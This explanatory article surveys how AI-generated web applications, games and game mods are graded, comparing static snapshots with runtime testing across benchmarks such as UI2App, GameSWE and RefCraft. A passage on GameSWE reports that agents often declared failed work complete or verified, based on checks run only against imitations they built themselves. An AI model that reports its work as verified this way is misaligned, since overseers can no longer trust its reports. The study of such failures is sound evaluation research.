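# Grading interactive AI outputs by running them over time

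## What is being graded, and what does a snapshot show?

AI agents now build websites, applications and games from a short request, and they operate existing software on people's behalf. Before anyone relies on the result, a test program, another AI model or a person has to grade whether it works. The grader can inspect the output by reading the source code or looking at the first screen, or can run the output and use it. Inspection takes much less work, but it misses some defects.

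In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models screenshots of web applications and asked for working versions. One set of screenshots included a text editor, with a toolbar of formatting buttons above an empty document. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned a page that looks like a working editor, but the document area accepts no text and the toolbar icons have no code attached to them. Given the same screenshots, four of the other five models produced a document area that accepts typing.

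Other applications show the same gap between appearance and behaviour as the editor. Over 95 applications, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first for visual match to the screenshots, with 73.2 points out of 100, but scored only 8.1 for working interactions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.3 for visual match and 36.8 for interactions. The two models were nearly equal on appearance but far apart on behaviour, though all six models tested have newer successors, so the scores are probably out of date. An engineer at Anthropic found the same problem in a game maker built by a single agent. The editing screens looked as expected and the characters appeared in play mode, but "nothing responded to input". The link between the character definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing visible in the interface showed this.

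An artifact is the interactive thing an agent delivers, such as a web application or a game. A snapshot is evidence from a single moment, or from no execution, such as source code, page structure, one screenshot or one stored state. Static grading uses only snapshots, while runtime grading uses what happens as the artifact runs, usually while receiving input. A delayed failure is a defect that appears only after some input, elapsed time or accumulated state.

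### An artifact, or an agent at work

"Grading" can mean two different tasks here. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems and 29 benchmarks, separates evidence about the delivered artifact from evidence about the process that made it. The same distinction applies between judging a shop that an agent built and judging an agent that buys something in an existing shop.

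In the first job, the grader is testing the software, and whoever clicks through it only supplies the input. In the second, the grader assumes that the software works and tests the agent's conduct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight, when the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database. For tasks that change data, WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, likewise checks that the order exists in the shop's records, since a confirmation page proves little. OSWorld, which covers a whole operating system, uses scripts to inspect files, settings and databases once the agent has stopped. These final-state checks leave out whatever the agent did along the way.

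*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed check has two possible causes when an AI agent does the testing. The application may lack the function, or the agent may have failed to find or trigger it.

### The parts of a harness

A harness is the software that takes an artifact as a folder of files and produces a verdict on it. (Developers also use the word for the scaffolding that lets a model act as an agent.) The grading harness works in five steps.

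The grader first builds the artifact by installing the libraries its code depends on and compiling the code. Many artifacts fail at this stage. In Chen and colleagues' test, 101 of 570 applications still failed to build or show a home page after up to three rounds of repair. About a third of those failures came from importing an icon that the installed library does not contain.

Then it launches the artifact, normally in an isolated environment with its own web address. The launch can fail even if the build succeeded. One marketplace application compiled without errors but crashed as soon as its home page loaded, because the page used a component that the model had never imported.

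Next it drives the artifact by clicking, pressing keys and waiting. For web pages the usual tool is a browser-automation library such as Microsoft's Playwright, which lets a program operate a real browser. The program navigates the page using the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements (headings, buttons, input fields) that the browser builds from the page's code and that scripts change while the page runs. In scripted driving, someone fixes the sequence of actions in advance, while in agentic driving an AI agent chooses each action based on what it has just observed.

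Meanwhile, the harness records the states and actions of each run in order. This record, called the trajectory, typically includes screenshots, copies of the DOM and error messages. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds continuous screen video and sound. Liu, Zou and colleagues attach a counter to every JavaScript statement at the build step, so their record also shows how much of the code has run.

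The last step is judging, which requires an oracle, a rule or reference that settles which observed behaviour is correct. Oracles vary greatly in strength. The harness of *I-WebGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive scientific pages, lists the interactive elements on a page, acts on each one and counts any change in the DOM as a response. That rule would catch the dead editor, but it would miss the fault in an online shop that GPT-5.4 built in the UI2App test. Clicking "add to cart" in that shop raises the counter at the top of the page to 1, which changes the DOM, but the cart page still shows an empty cart. An oracle that requires the chosen product to appear in the cart would reject the shop.

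### False passes and false fails

A grader can err in two directions. A false pass accepts something that does not work, and a false fail rejects something that does. Suppose that a grader judges 100 artifacts, and that careful human testers have established that 60 of them work and 40 do not (the counts are invented):

| | Works | Does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 54 | 10 (false passes) |
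| Grader rejects | 6 (false fails) | 30 |

Precision is the share of a grader's verdicts of one kind that are correct. The grader rejected 36 artifacts, of which 30 were broken, so its precision in finding broken artifacts is 30/36, or 83%. Recall is the share of the real cases that the grader found, here 30 of 40 broken artifacts, or 75%. False fails lower this precision, and false passes lower this recall. For acceptances, the same table gives a precision of 54/64 (84%) and a recall of 54/60 (90%), so interpreting either measure requires knowing which verdict it describes.

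The raw agreement rate, 84 out of 100 in this table, doesn't show whether the grader tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones. It also gives too much credit to undiscriminating graders, since one that accepted everything would still agree with the testers 60 times out of 100.

The columns of such a table depend on people, who can be swayed by looks too. Among 50 pairs of applications that Liu, Zou and colleagues' harness had scored far apart, the human vote disagreed with the harness's scores once. The rater preferred a polished game page that crashes when play begins over a plainer Sudoku that works.

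### What each snapshot establishes

Source code shows what its author attempted. A human or machine reading it can see whether a button has code attached, whether the syntax is valid and whether the program includes error handling. It is harder to tell from the code whether a user can reach a feature. Liu, Zou and colleagues give the example of a broken button on the entry page that blocks access to every feature behind it, while the code for those features is still in the files and earns credit.

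Still, source code is better evidence than the opening example might suggest. Chen and colleagues had a model grade interactions from code and screenshots alone, and compared its labels with those of people who had used the applications. Where both sides thought that an interaction was present, they agreed on 81.8% of 868 items about whether it worked, partly worked or failed. The six models' average scores came out in the same order either way, with a correlation of 0.991. So this kind of static grading seems good enough to rank the builders, at least when they differ as much as these six did. For a verdict on one feature of one application, an error in nearly every fifth case is a lot. (The comparison also left out applications that failed to build.)

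The page structure, or DOM, shows which elements and text exist at a given moment, including those outside the visible part of the screen. It is particularly useful for proving that something is absent. One generated dashboard seemed to lack two sections of the original, but a screenshot could not rule out that they were further down the page. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the sections did not exist by searching the page text at seven addresses and measuring the page height, which was exactly one screen. The DOM would also have revealed that the editor didn't work before anyone typed, since a search for editable regions found none in GPT-5.4's page and three in Claude's, but someone has to think of running that search. Finding a button in the DOM is also no evidence of what clicking it does.

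A first screenshot shows a page's layout, colour and legible text, and confirms that the page loads. Even this requires running the page briefly. Chen and colleagues' capture program waits three seconds after the basic page has loaded, then up to six more for images and other assets and up to three for animations to finish. The screenshot doesn't show anything that depends on earlier actions. For example, a cart page opened directly shows an empty cart whether or not items can be added to it.

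An application's appearance gives some information about the model that built it. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' results for 17 models, the models' average scores for appearance and usability had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.36 when the two scores were compared across individual applications. Those appearance scores were based on up to five screenshots from a whole session, which is more than a first screen shows.

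The final state of a database shows that an effect took place, regardless of what the page or the agent reported. If the reservation is in the table, the booking happened. For an agent's task, this is often the strongest single piece of evidence.

Researchers have good practical reasons to keep grading snapshots. Most snapshot checks are written as ordinary code, and Anthropic describes graders of this type as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, though brittle when a valid solution takes an unexpected form. A fixed formula gives the same files the same score every time, so research groups can compare their results. Using the running page takes time. In one Anthropic experiment, an evaluator agent navigated the live page in each of 5 to 15 rounds of redesign, and a full run, including generation, took up to four hours.

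### From matching a reference to using the page

The first systems of this kind had no behaviour to grade. In *pix2code*, Beltramelli (2017) trained a neural network to turn a picture of an interface into code in a small layout language, and scored it by the share of code tokens that differed from the reference code. The error for web pages was about 12% with the simplest decoding method. The score excluded the wording on labels, which the system filled in at random.

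Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Design2Code* that many different programs can draw the same page, and that a small change in the code can ruin how the page looks. They therefore compared screenshots instead of code, for 484 real web pages. One score measures overall resemblance with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers that a program can compare. For finer detail, their program detects blocks of text in both screenshots, pairs them by wording, and scores how much of the page it matched and how well the paired blocks agree in text, position and colour. The position score for a pair is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two centres as fractions of the page. A button that sits a tenth of the page too far to the right gets 0.9. Because this score measures only position, a button in the right place gets 1 even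 if it does nothing when clicked.

Si and colleagues also asked people whether each copy could replace the original page, judging only by appearance and content. The majority said it could for 49% of a sample of pages generated by GPT-4V. *WebCode2M* (2024) added a comparison of the two pages' DOM trees, so its score also covered structure, but not behaviour.

Yang and colleagues describe how researchers next gave the rendered page to a language model or a vision model to judge. They first supplied a reference design with the page and later a list of written criteria, so grading no longer required one correct picture. Others opened the page in a browser and interacted with it, first through fixed scripts and then through agents that plan their own steps. Researchers still use the older methods alongside the newer ones.

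*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much can be graded from source code and an initial rendering. It collected 1,572 real requests from users of a commercial AI service and scored the resulting pages on 24 metrics. Four metrics use a screenshot and the rest use code, in some cases after loading the page. Much of this grading doesn't require anyone to use the page. Standard tools check syntax, accessibility and loading speed. Other checks test whether the images and other files that a page refers to can be reached, and measure the largest blank rectangle on the screen. The harness also loads the page in a browser without a visible window to detect start-up errors, and deducts 20 points from 100 for each error per thousand lines of code. Static grading is probably better for such checks, since a tester clicking around would do them more slowly and less consistently.

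To judge whether the page does what the user asked for, a language model compares the code with a checklist. The page does not run for this metric. If the request is for a countdown timer that plays a sound at the end, the model can find the code for the countdown and the sound, but it can't see whether they work. Users care about this area most, judging by a survey of 141 people at the company that supplied the requests, in which it received the largest of nine weights, 13.8%. Liu, Fu and colleagues repeated their model-judged metrics three times on 50 requests and found that the scores varied much less between runs than between models. The scores are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong. By September, the rule had changed in WebCraftBench, whose first author is also Chenxu Liu. There, a required function counts only if someone can reach it in the running application and see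 it work.

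## Which failures appear only after an output has run?

Defects differ in how long a grader must use an artifact to find them and in which inputs the grader must try. A grader can find a dead button with one click, but has to finish a round to find that a game's clock runs too fast from the second round onward.

### Runs, states and the earliest witness

At any moment a running program is in some state, which includes what is on the screen and everything the program holds in memory or storage. A run is a sequence of states and inputs,

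s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ,

where s₀ is the state after loading, each a is an input such as a click, and each s is the state that follows it. Waiting counts as an input, because clocks and animations change the state even if nobody touches anything. A snapshot check is a test on one of these states. A runtime check can use the whole sequence, including the order of events.

Many delayed failures escape snapshot checks because the bad state comes later than the one the grader looked at. Others escape because no single state is wrong. In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build games from long design documents, then compared the source code with what happened in play. In one game, *Strata Keepers*, entering a certain zone should use up two working days, but the program subtracts the two days in two places, so 20 remaining days become 16. Having 16 days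 left is valid in itself, so to see the error, a grader has to know that there were 20 before and that the player entered a zone that should use up only two.

The screen also shows only part of the state. In *Abyssal Chain*, another of these games, running out of oxygen should immediately set the Hull value to 0. One build showed the correct end screen for a drowned player but left Hull at 100, so even a well-timed screenshot would not have revealed the error.

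Source code is the rule for computing the next state from the current one and the input. A reader who also knew the libraries and the data could in principle work out any run in advance, but this means executing the program by hand, and readers take short cuts. The source-code grader gave *Strata Keepers* full marks for the zone rule. The program does contain code that charges for the zone, but a second piece of code charges for it again.

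A defect's earliest witness is the shortest run that exposes it, meaning the run with the fewest inputs and, among runs with equally few, the least waiting. For the marketplace application that crashed on opening its home page, that run has no inputs. For the text editor that accepts no text, it is a click in the document and one keystroke. For the clock that speeds up in the second round, it is a complete round, a click on the restart button and a second or two of watching.

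The harness has to run the output for at least as long as the earliest witness. If every test run is shorter, the grader will miss the defect, however well it judges what it sees. A longer run also has to contain the right inputs, and an hour of random clicking may never fill a cart, log out and log in again. Whether a run counts as a witness also depends on the oracle, and one that checks only for crashes would never find a witness for the double charge in *Strata Keepers*.

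### Bad events and missing events

Some failures are bad events, which theorists call safety violations, and others are required events that never happen, which they call liveness violations. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from browser games that coding agents built. In a version of *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a paddle and ball, the page loads, but the physics code throws an error after the game starts and the controls stop working. A tester can stop there, because nothing later undoes the crash. In a game resembling *Tetris*, the level should go up when the player reaches a target score, but it does not.

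The second defect is hard to establish because no finite run can refute the claim that the level will rise eventually. If a tester reaches the target score and sees no change for a minute, the level might still rise in the next second. An oracle therefore needs a time limit, for example that the level must rise within one second of the score reaching the target. Missing that limit is a bad event that a finite run can show.

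The time limit has to start when the condition becomes true. If the player never reaches the target score, the run gives no evidence about the level and justifies neither a pass nor a fail, so Lee and colleagues mark the rule as unverified. The length of the limit depends partly on a judgement about how long users will wait. A tenth of a second would wrongly fail working applications that fetch data from a slow server, while ten minutes would pass applications that any user would have abandoned, and would make testing very slow. Specifications often say only "immediately", so someone has to choose a number. One of Lee and colleagues' test programs waits at most eight frames for a counter to move from 59 to 60, which is about 0.13 seconds at 60 frames per second.

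Sometimes an event in the program shows when a test can stop waiting. In *GameSWE*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair and write mods, the add-ons that players install in released games. One bug report for a mod of *The Binding of Isaac* concerned an enemy called Headcase, whose shots became harmless if it died while they were in the air. After an attempted repair by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the shots still vanished within 0.2 seconds of the enemy's death, and the player's health stayed at 12 half-hearts. Once the shots are gone, they can't do any damage, so the test can fail the repair at that point without anyone having to guess how long to wait.

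### What triggers a delayed failure

To plan a run, a tester needs to know what triggers each failure. The documented cases fall under six triggers: the first input, a sequence of inputs, elapsed time, accumulated state, the end and restart of a session, and saving and reloading. These triggers overlap, and some defects appear only when two or three of them occur together.

*Breakout* fails at about the first input. So does *Chameleon Slide*, in which pressing a colour key should instantly recolour a character at rest, but the character stays green. A harness that tries each control once has a good chance of catching such defects. Other defects show only while an input is held down. In *Rainwright*, holding an input previews a building, and the preview should turn red if there is too little water to build it. With 8% water left and at least 25% needed, the preview stays teal, because the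 program updates its refusal flag only when the player lets go. A harness that compares the screen before the press with the screen after the release would miss this, and the source-code grader gave the rule full marks.

Other failures appear only after a sequence of inputs, each of which works by itself. Yang and colleagues had their evaluator examine a game in the style of *Super Mario* written by Claude Opus 4.7. The evaluator first gave it 8.0 for functionality because all the mechanics were in the code. In play, the jump was too short to clear the first gap. Jump length depends on the character's speed and gravity, while gap width depends on the level layout, so every number can look reasonable until someone runs to the edge and jumps. The evaluator then lowered the score to 7.0, which seems generous for a platform game if nobody can get past the first gap. But a single failed jump is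 weak evidence, since a player who takes off too early will fall into a gap of any size, so proving the defect requires either jumping from the very edge or measuring the jump and the gap.

The order of inputs can also matter because it determines where the player is. Shen and colleagues asked for a mod of *Stardew Valley* that lets a flute summon the player's horse indoors as well as outdoors. The version by Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, loads correctly and summons the horse outdoors but not in the farmhouse.

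Some failures appear only after a certain amount of time has passed, and no input can make them appear sooner. You et al. describe a gold-mining game with a countdown and a target score. A player who reaches the target should clear the level, but the game still declares failure when the countdown ends. Until then, everything on the screen is consistent with a working game.

Some failures depend on accumulated state, such as points, cards or items in a cart. For example, human reviewers noted that level progression in the *Tetris*-like game was hard to verify in a short session of ordinary play. In *Siege Deck 2D*, one of Lee and colleagues' games, a player at the deck limit should lose a card when taking a new one as a reward, but instead gets the reward and loses nothing. A tester who stops after two or three fights with a small deck would see only correct behaviour.

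The end of a session runs code that has not run before. In *Chroma Bastion*, a player finished with 4,869 points, but the program prepared to submit 2,760, a constant it never replaced with the real score. In a card game resembling *UNO*, emptying one's hand should end the round at once, but it doesn't. In the gold-mining game, items the player has bought disappear when the next level begins. Programs also have to restore the right state after a restart. One of Shen and colleagues' tests checks this for a mod of *Garry's Mod*. A simulated player receives 70 rounds of ammunition, picks up another 50, dies, and must have 70 again after coming back to life. A second server process must then restore the same 70 rounds for that player.

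Saving and reloading can expose failures that don't appear in a fresh session. One *Don't Starve Together* mod has an option that affects whether players can repair a certain statue with marble. GPT-6 Astra's fix for this mod passed 18 of 19 tests, failing only the one in which the player had saved a game containing the statue before turning the option on. Two other submissions for the same game crashed while the game was saving the world, so a tester who never saved would have missed both crashes.

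### A one-minute game with five bugs

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that someone asks an agent for a browser game in which apples fall for 60 seconds and the player catches them by moving a basket with the arrow keys. A red apple is worth 1 point and a golden apple 3. When the score reaches 10, the apples should fall faster. At the end, a screen shows the score and a button for playing again. The agent delivers a game with five bugs:

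- **A.** The instructions on the start panel are dark grey on black.
- **B.** The start panel stays on the screen during play and hides half of the field.
- **C.** The program speeds up the apples only if the score is exactly 10, and a golden apple can take it from 8 to 11 or from 9 to 12.
- **D.** The program resets the score to 0 just before it writes the end screen, so every round ends with "0 points".
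- **E.** The button for playing again starts a new clock without stopping the old one, so the second round lasts 30 seconds.

In the table, each test that runs the game includes the ones to its left. The restart test, for example, consists of a full round of normal play, a click on the play-again button and a few seconds of watching.

| Bug | Earliest witness | Code reader | First screenshot | One click | Full round | Restart |
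|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loading the page | If it compares the colours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | One click | If it notices the missing step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | One click, four golden apples in a row | If it tries scores around 10 | No | No | About one round in three | About one round in three |
| D | One click, one catch, 60 seconds | Probably | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | Two clicks, about 62 seconds | If it follows the clock into round two | No | No | No | Yes |

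The first screenshot shows one bug, one click reveals two, and a full round reveals three and perhaps a fourth. Whether bug C appears depends on luck. If one catch in four is golden, the chance u(n) that the score lands exactly on n at some point satisfies u(n) = ¾ u(n − 1) + ¼ u(n − 3), with u(0) = 1 and u = 0 for negative n. This gives u(10) ≈ 0.67, so in about two rounds out of three the score lands on 10 and the apples speed up as they should.

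To find bug D, a harness has to play the game as well as run it for long enough. If it clicks the start button and waits a full minute without playing, the end screen will show "0 points", which is correct for a round without a catch. If it then starts a second round, it will still find bug E, because that needs no skill. So a long idle run can find the bug with the latest witness and miss two with earlier witnesses.

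All five bugs are in the code, and a good reader might find D faster than any player, because it comes from two lines in the wrong order. But a reader that checks only whether each requested feature has code would pass the game, because the instructions, the faster apples, the score, the end screen and the second round all have code.

This example is also convenient because no bug keeps a tester from finding the others. If the start button hadn't worked, a tester would have found that failure and learned nothing about C, D and E. The number of bugs found in a badly broken artifact is therefore a minimum, and fixing the first may reveal others.

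### How common these failures are

Individual cases are little evidence of how often these failures occur. The most useful count comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested whether mods work inside real games. They chose mods because a mod runs inside a program its author does not control, and whether it works depends on what that program does as it loads, saves, restarts and runs other mods.

Their benchmark has 150 tasks in 12 games, including *Minecraft*, *Terraria* and *RimWorld*. In 100 of the tasks, the agent receives an existing mod with defects and reports of the symptoms. In the other 50, it writes a new mod from a request. The researchers wrote all the tests by hand. They began with 250 candidate tasks and kept one only if a reference solution passed every test, the starting code failed every test of the requested change, and a person who played through the task confirmed that the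 description matched the game.

The harness has four stages. It builds the mod with the game's own tools, loads it into the real game or its server with any mods it depends on, runs the tests inside the game, and then shuts the session down and checks that it ends cleanly. Each test starts from a chosen situation, performs a series of actions and checks the result. A typical task has 11 tests of the requested change and 4 tests of things that worked before. The agent succeeds only if the mod gets through all four stages and passes every test. If a crash prevents a test from running, the harness records that test as unobserved, so one crash does not look like many failures.

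Seven models each attempted every task once, and 617 of the 1,050 attempts failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 69.0% of tasks when each game counts equally. GPT-6 Astra solved 61.0%, and the three weakest models solved 25.0% or less. Of the 617 failures, 99 left the code unchanged and 113 stopped before any test ran. Another 389 failed at least one test of the requested change in the running game, and the last 16 passed those tests but failed somewhere else. In 427 of the 617 failures (69%), by Shen and colleagues' count, the attempt got as far as loading into the game and failed either during loading or in the tests.

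Many of these 389 mods were nearly right: 180 failed at most two tests of the requested change and passed at least as many as they failed. The stronger models' failures also came later. For the four best models, failed tests of the requested change made up 74% to 81% of failures, compared with 29% to 68% for the other three, which more often broke the build or changed nothing. As models improve, a grader that only compiles the code will probably catch a smaller share of failures, since proportionally fewer will be build errors.

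Shen and colleagues probably overstate their case when they write that no check outside the running game would reveal the 427 failures. They did not have anyone grade the same mods by reading the code, and some of the errors look findable that way. In a repair for the card game *Balatro*, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed the name of a card to the game's card-making function as the eighth argument instead of the seventh, so the game dealt random cards. Someone comparing the mod with the game's code could have spotted this. The 427 failures also include simple ones that appear as soon as the mod loads, so the count is an upper limit for failures that need a long or unusual run.

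The agents also had no access to the game, the other mods or the tests, and in several cases they had no compiler, though they could read and edit the code and run commands. An agent that could open the card pack in *Balatro* would have seen the wrong cards immediately. The 69% therefore describes agents that couldn't play what they built, and agents that can would presumably catch some of these failures themselves.

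Without the game, the agents tested their work against imitations of it that they had written themselves. In 432 of the 617 failed attempts (70%), the agent submitted its work as complete. In at least 191 (31%), its final message stated that its own checks had passed or that it had verified the work. Many of these messages may have been accurate about the checks and wrong about what they proved. Kimi K3.1 Pro reported that all 177 of its checks for the *Balatro* repair had passed, but those checks never used the game's card-making function. For the Headcase repair, GPT-6 Astra wrote a test of the very bug in the report and passed it, by calling the shot's code directly on an imitation object. Whether the real game would call that code at the right moment was exactly what the imitation could not show. (The figure of 191 comes from an automatic search for certain phrases, and it includes agents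 that reported only a successful syntax check.)

Agents' confidence was a poor predictor of whether their mods would pass the tests. In one repair for *Slay the Spire*, GPT-6 Astra reported that it had been unable to compile or test anything, but its mod passed all 26 tests. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that all its scenarios passed, but its mod failed 2 of the 26. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reported confidence that its work was complete and correct, but its mod failed 22.

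Running the outputs made a difference mainly by testing the requested behaviour. When Shen and colleagues ignored the tests of things that had worked before, no model's success rate rose by more than 3.5 percentage points. They also loaded three popular but unrelated mods alongside the agents' mods in four games. Test results changed in only three of 269 confirmed comparisons, each time because the harness wrongly attributed another mod's error message to the agent's mod. So when these agents got the requested change right, they rarely broke anything else that the tests could detect.

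*Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) examines what compiling or starting proves about a generated game. Four small open-weight models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, wrote mini-games for the Unity game engine from 26 designs, in 858 attempts. When the models worked from a description in ordinary language, 54% of the programs compiled on average and 43% also started without crashing. Their score for containing the specified mechanics was about 0.12 out of 1. Even that score overstates the match, because three of the 26 reference games have an empty list of steps for winning, and the formula gives full marks when it compares two empty lists. This produces a score of 3/26, or about 0.12, whatever the models write.

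Other attempts used a structured description that a program had extracted from the finished reference game. When that description covered only the game's behaviour, just 14% of the generated programs started, but their scores for mechanics rose to between 0.82 and 1.00. Liu and Tatar conclude that compiling is a misleading signal in this setting, because the condition with the most running programs had the fewest specified mechanics.

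The conclusion about compiling seems right, but the mechanics score is itself static grading. It compares the generated source code with the reference code, event by event and condition by condition, and expects matching names. A game that can be won through a differently named function could score zero. The structured descriptions also contained the reference game's code for each behaviour, so the models that received them could score well by copying. None of Mage's four measures involves playing the game, so they don't show how many of the 43% that started could also be won.

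## What can a fixed browser script establish about a web application?

A browser script is a list of actions and checks written before the test begins, so every application gets the same test, and a second run on the same application should give nearly the same result. The result establishes more when the checks are stricter. The weakest checks accept any change on the page after a click, while the strongest follow a whole task, such as buying something, and require a particular result along the way.

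### From a click to a verdict

In a shop that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview built for the UI2App test, adding a product doesn't update the cart. A script could catch this fault by clicking "add to cart", opening the cart page and looking for the product. For each action, the script must find the control, either by searching the DOM for a button with certain text or by using fixed coordinates. It then acts, for instance by clicking or typing, and waits for the page to respond. Finally, it captures evidence, such as a screenshot or a copy of the DOM, and compares it with what the test requires.

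A mistake in any of these operations can produce a wrong verdict, and reaching the right page can be hard. Generated applications often put their pages behind a login form or a welcome screen, so a simple script would take screenshots of the same screen repeatedly. The capture program that Chen, Guo and colleagues wrote for UI2App gets past these screens by placing an invented login record in the browser's storage or by filling in the form with invented details. The script also has to reach the cart page by clicking, as a customer would, because opening the page by its address can empty the cart even when the shop works correctly.

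A script can check more than the page itself. *MacroBench* (2025) tests programs that language models write to operate websites, and it checks their effects in the DOM, database snapshots and the server's request log. Many generated pages have no server, so a script can check only what the browser holds and shows.

### Any change at all

*I-WebGenBench* uses the weakest comparison. It has 201 tasks, each asking for an interactive page that explains a scientific paper. Its harness clicks the buttons, fills in the text fields and moves each slider to its midpoint, while a browser feature called a MutationObserver reports any change in the DOM. The benchmark defines two measures over the set S of tasks. The build success rate is

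BSR = (number of applications in S that build) / |S|,

and the interaction rate is

IR = (number of applications in S in which at least one action changes the DOM) / |S|.

The published results can't come from the second formula. An application that doesn't build can't respond to anything, so IR should never exceed BSR. But on the biology tasks, Qwen-3-Max has a BSR of 48.8% and an IR of 54.5%. One chart in the paper compares responsive controls with all controls and labels the result IR, so the reported IR is probably the share of controls that respond in applications that build.

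The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the five subject areas. The last column is a vision model's score, based on screenshots from the same runs, for whether the changes made scientific sense.

| Model | Build success rate (%) | Interaction rate (%) | Interaction score from screenshots (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1 | 53.9 | 27.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5 | 41.6 | 13.9 |
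| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 92.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 97.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |

The gap between the first two measures ranges from 45 points for GPT-5.4 to 82 for Qwen 3.5. If IR is a share of controls, most of GPT-5.4's applications may respond to some input but also contain controls that do nothing, so its gap does not mean that almost half of them are unresponsive.

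A script that counts any change to the page as success will pass some broken controls. A temperature slider in a chemistry simulation would pass if it updated its own label but not the reaction curve. A running animation may also change the DOM without a click, so a well-designed script would first record how the page changes when left alone.

The rule also fails some applications that work. Many games and simulations draw on a canvas, a single DOM element whose pixels the program paints, so a ball can cross the screen or a score can rise without any change to the DOM. A slider already at its midpoint won't move when the harness sets it there. The observer's published settings cover added or removed elements and changed attributes, but they don't list new text inside an existing element. If the harness ignores such text, the rule could fail a counter that correctly goes from 1 to 2.

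The last column of the table suggests that these errors matter. The vision model scored Qwen 3.5 above Kimi K2.5, although Kimi's controls responded nearly three times as often. Perhaps many of Kimi's changes meant little, or many of Qwen's changes didn't register in the DOM. Qwen's higher score may also partly reflect appearance, for which its pages received 21.2 points out of 30 and Kimi's only 14.6. I-WebGenBench's interaction rate is probably most useful for finding controls to inspect, namely those that change neither the DOM nor the screen.

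### Before, during and after

Screenshots avoid the canvas problem because they record what the user sees. *ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) uses them for 1,825 tasks, ranging from vector graphics to games and management systems. Its harness opens each page in a browser without a visible window, performs a scripted interaction, and takes one screenshot before, one during and one after the interaction. A model judge then receives the three screenshots, the request, the builder's full answer with its code, and a checklist of ten criteria, five about what a user can see and five about the code.

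The middle picture can show faults that a before-and-after pair would miss. In *Rainwright*, the building preview had the wrong colour only while the player held an input, so a picture taken at that moment could reveal the fault. But three pictures can cover only a short interaction, and they don't show what happens in a second round or with a full cart.

In a study of 280 outputs from six models, the judge agreed with human experts on up to 90.95% of pairwise comparisons. Its ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with that of WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between generated web pages. Both figures measure agreement about which output or model is better, and the judge had read the code as well as seeing the screenshots. They are therefore weak evidence of how often three screenshots would expose one broken function.

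### A stated outcome for each action

A script can check more if someone first works out what each action should achieve. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 300 requests, each with screenshots of one to five existing pages that the new page should borrow from. It breaks every request into separate requirements, and a requirement about behaviour has to name the control, the action and the visible result. One example in its instructions is whether clicking "Details" on a research paper's card opens an area with both the abstract and a citation entry.

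The harness derives a capture script for each task from these requirements. It plans up to eight page states to reach, tries up to four candidate controls for each, and allows 900 milliseconds for the page to change. The judge sees the resulting screenshots and measurements, but not the source code.

The harness measures things that are hard to see in a picture, such as whether a click changed the DOM. It also checks the layout at three narrower widths and replaces lists with either no rows or 300 rows. The 300-row version tests, with little effort, how a page handles accumulated data that a short session would never produce. If a measurement isn't available, the harness records it as unavailable rather than as a pass.

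To see how much the measurements and action records add, Wang, Fang and colleagues graded the same pages again from screenshots alone. The number of core-function cases that the grader couldn't resolve rose from 26 of 918 (3%) to 437 (48%). The average overall score fell by only 4.6 points, so anyone looking just at averages would hardly have noticed the change.

A browser script has to check for a specific outcome. In a music sequencer built by Grok 4.6, the page follows its visual references, but the save function loses the user's edits. A script that only checks whether the page changes after a click could miss this fault, because a save button can show a message without saving anything. The script has to make an edit, save it, and check that the edit is still there.

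RefCraft also keeps good results elsewhere from hiding such a fault. A page's overall score is the lowest of three numbers: its average over all requirements, its weakest core function, and how well it follows the references. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.5 out of 100 on the requirements but 33.4 on core functions, and its overall score was 19.0. GPT-6 Astra led with 52.1 overall and 94.9 on core functions.

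The harness's verdicts matched people's less closely on interaction than on specific visual attributes such as colour and layout. Ten web developers judged 100 of the pages, and the researchers compared their median verdicts with the harness's using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for visual attributes, 0.55 for interaction and 0.47 for overall visual style. The developers also agreed less with each other about interaction and style, so part of the difference may be that these are harder to judge.

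A script's list of outcomes to check can still be incomplete. *WebRISE* (2026) argues that scripted checks in general can confirm that an action gets a response without defining which states a test should reach. It instead turns the requirements into a graph of states and transitions, with DOM and visual checks for each transition, so a tester can see which transitions nobody has tried.

### Whole tasks, and what to do after a failed step

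An end-to-end test follows a task from the first page to the final result. The tasks in *IWR-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come close to this. The builder receives a video of someone using a real website and the site's images, and has to work out how the site behaves and rebuild it. The harness then repeats the actions from the video on the copy. The 113 tasks contain 1,001 actions, about nine per task.

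An action fails if the harness can't find or use the control, or if a required result doesn't appear. A model judge checks for the result by comparing screenshots from before and after the action. There are only 403 of these checks, so more than half of the actions pass if the harness can perform them. A button that accepts a click but does nothing would pass at those steps, and the fault would show only if a later step depended on the button working.

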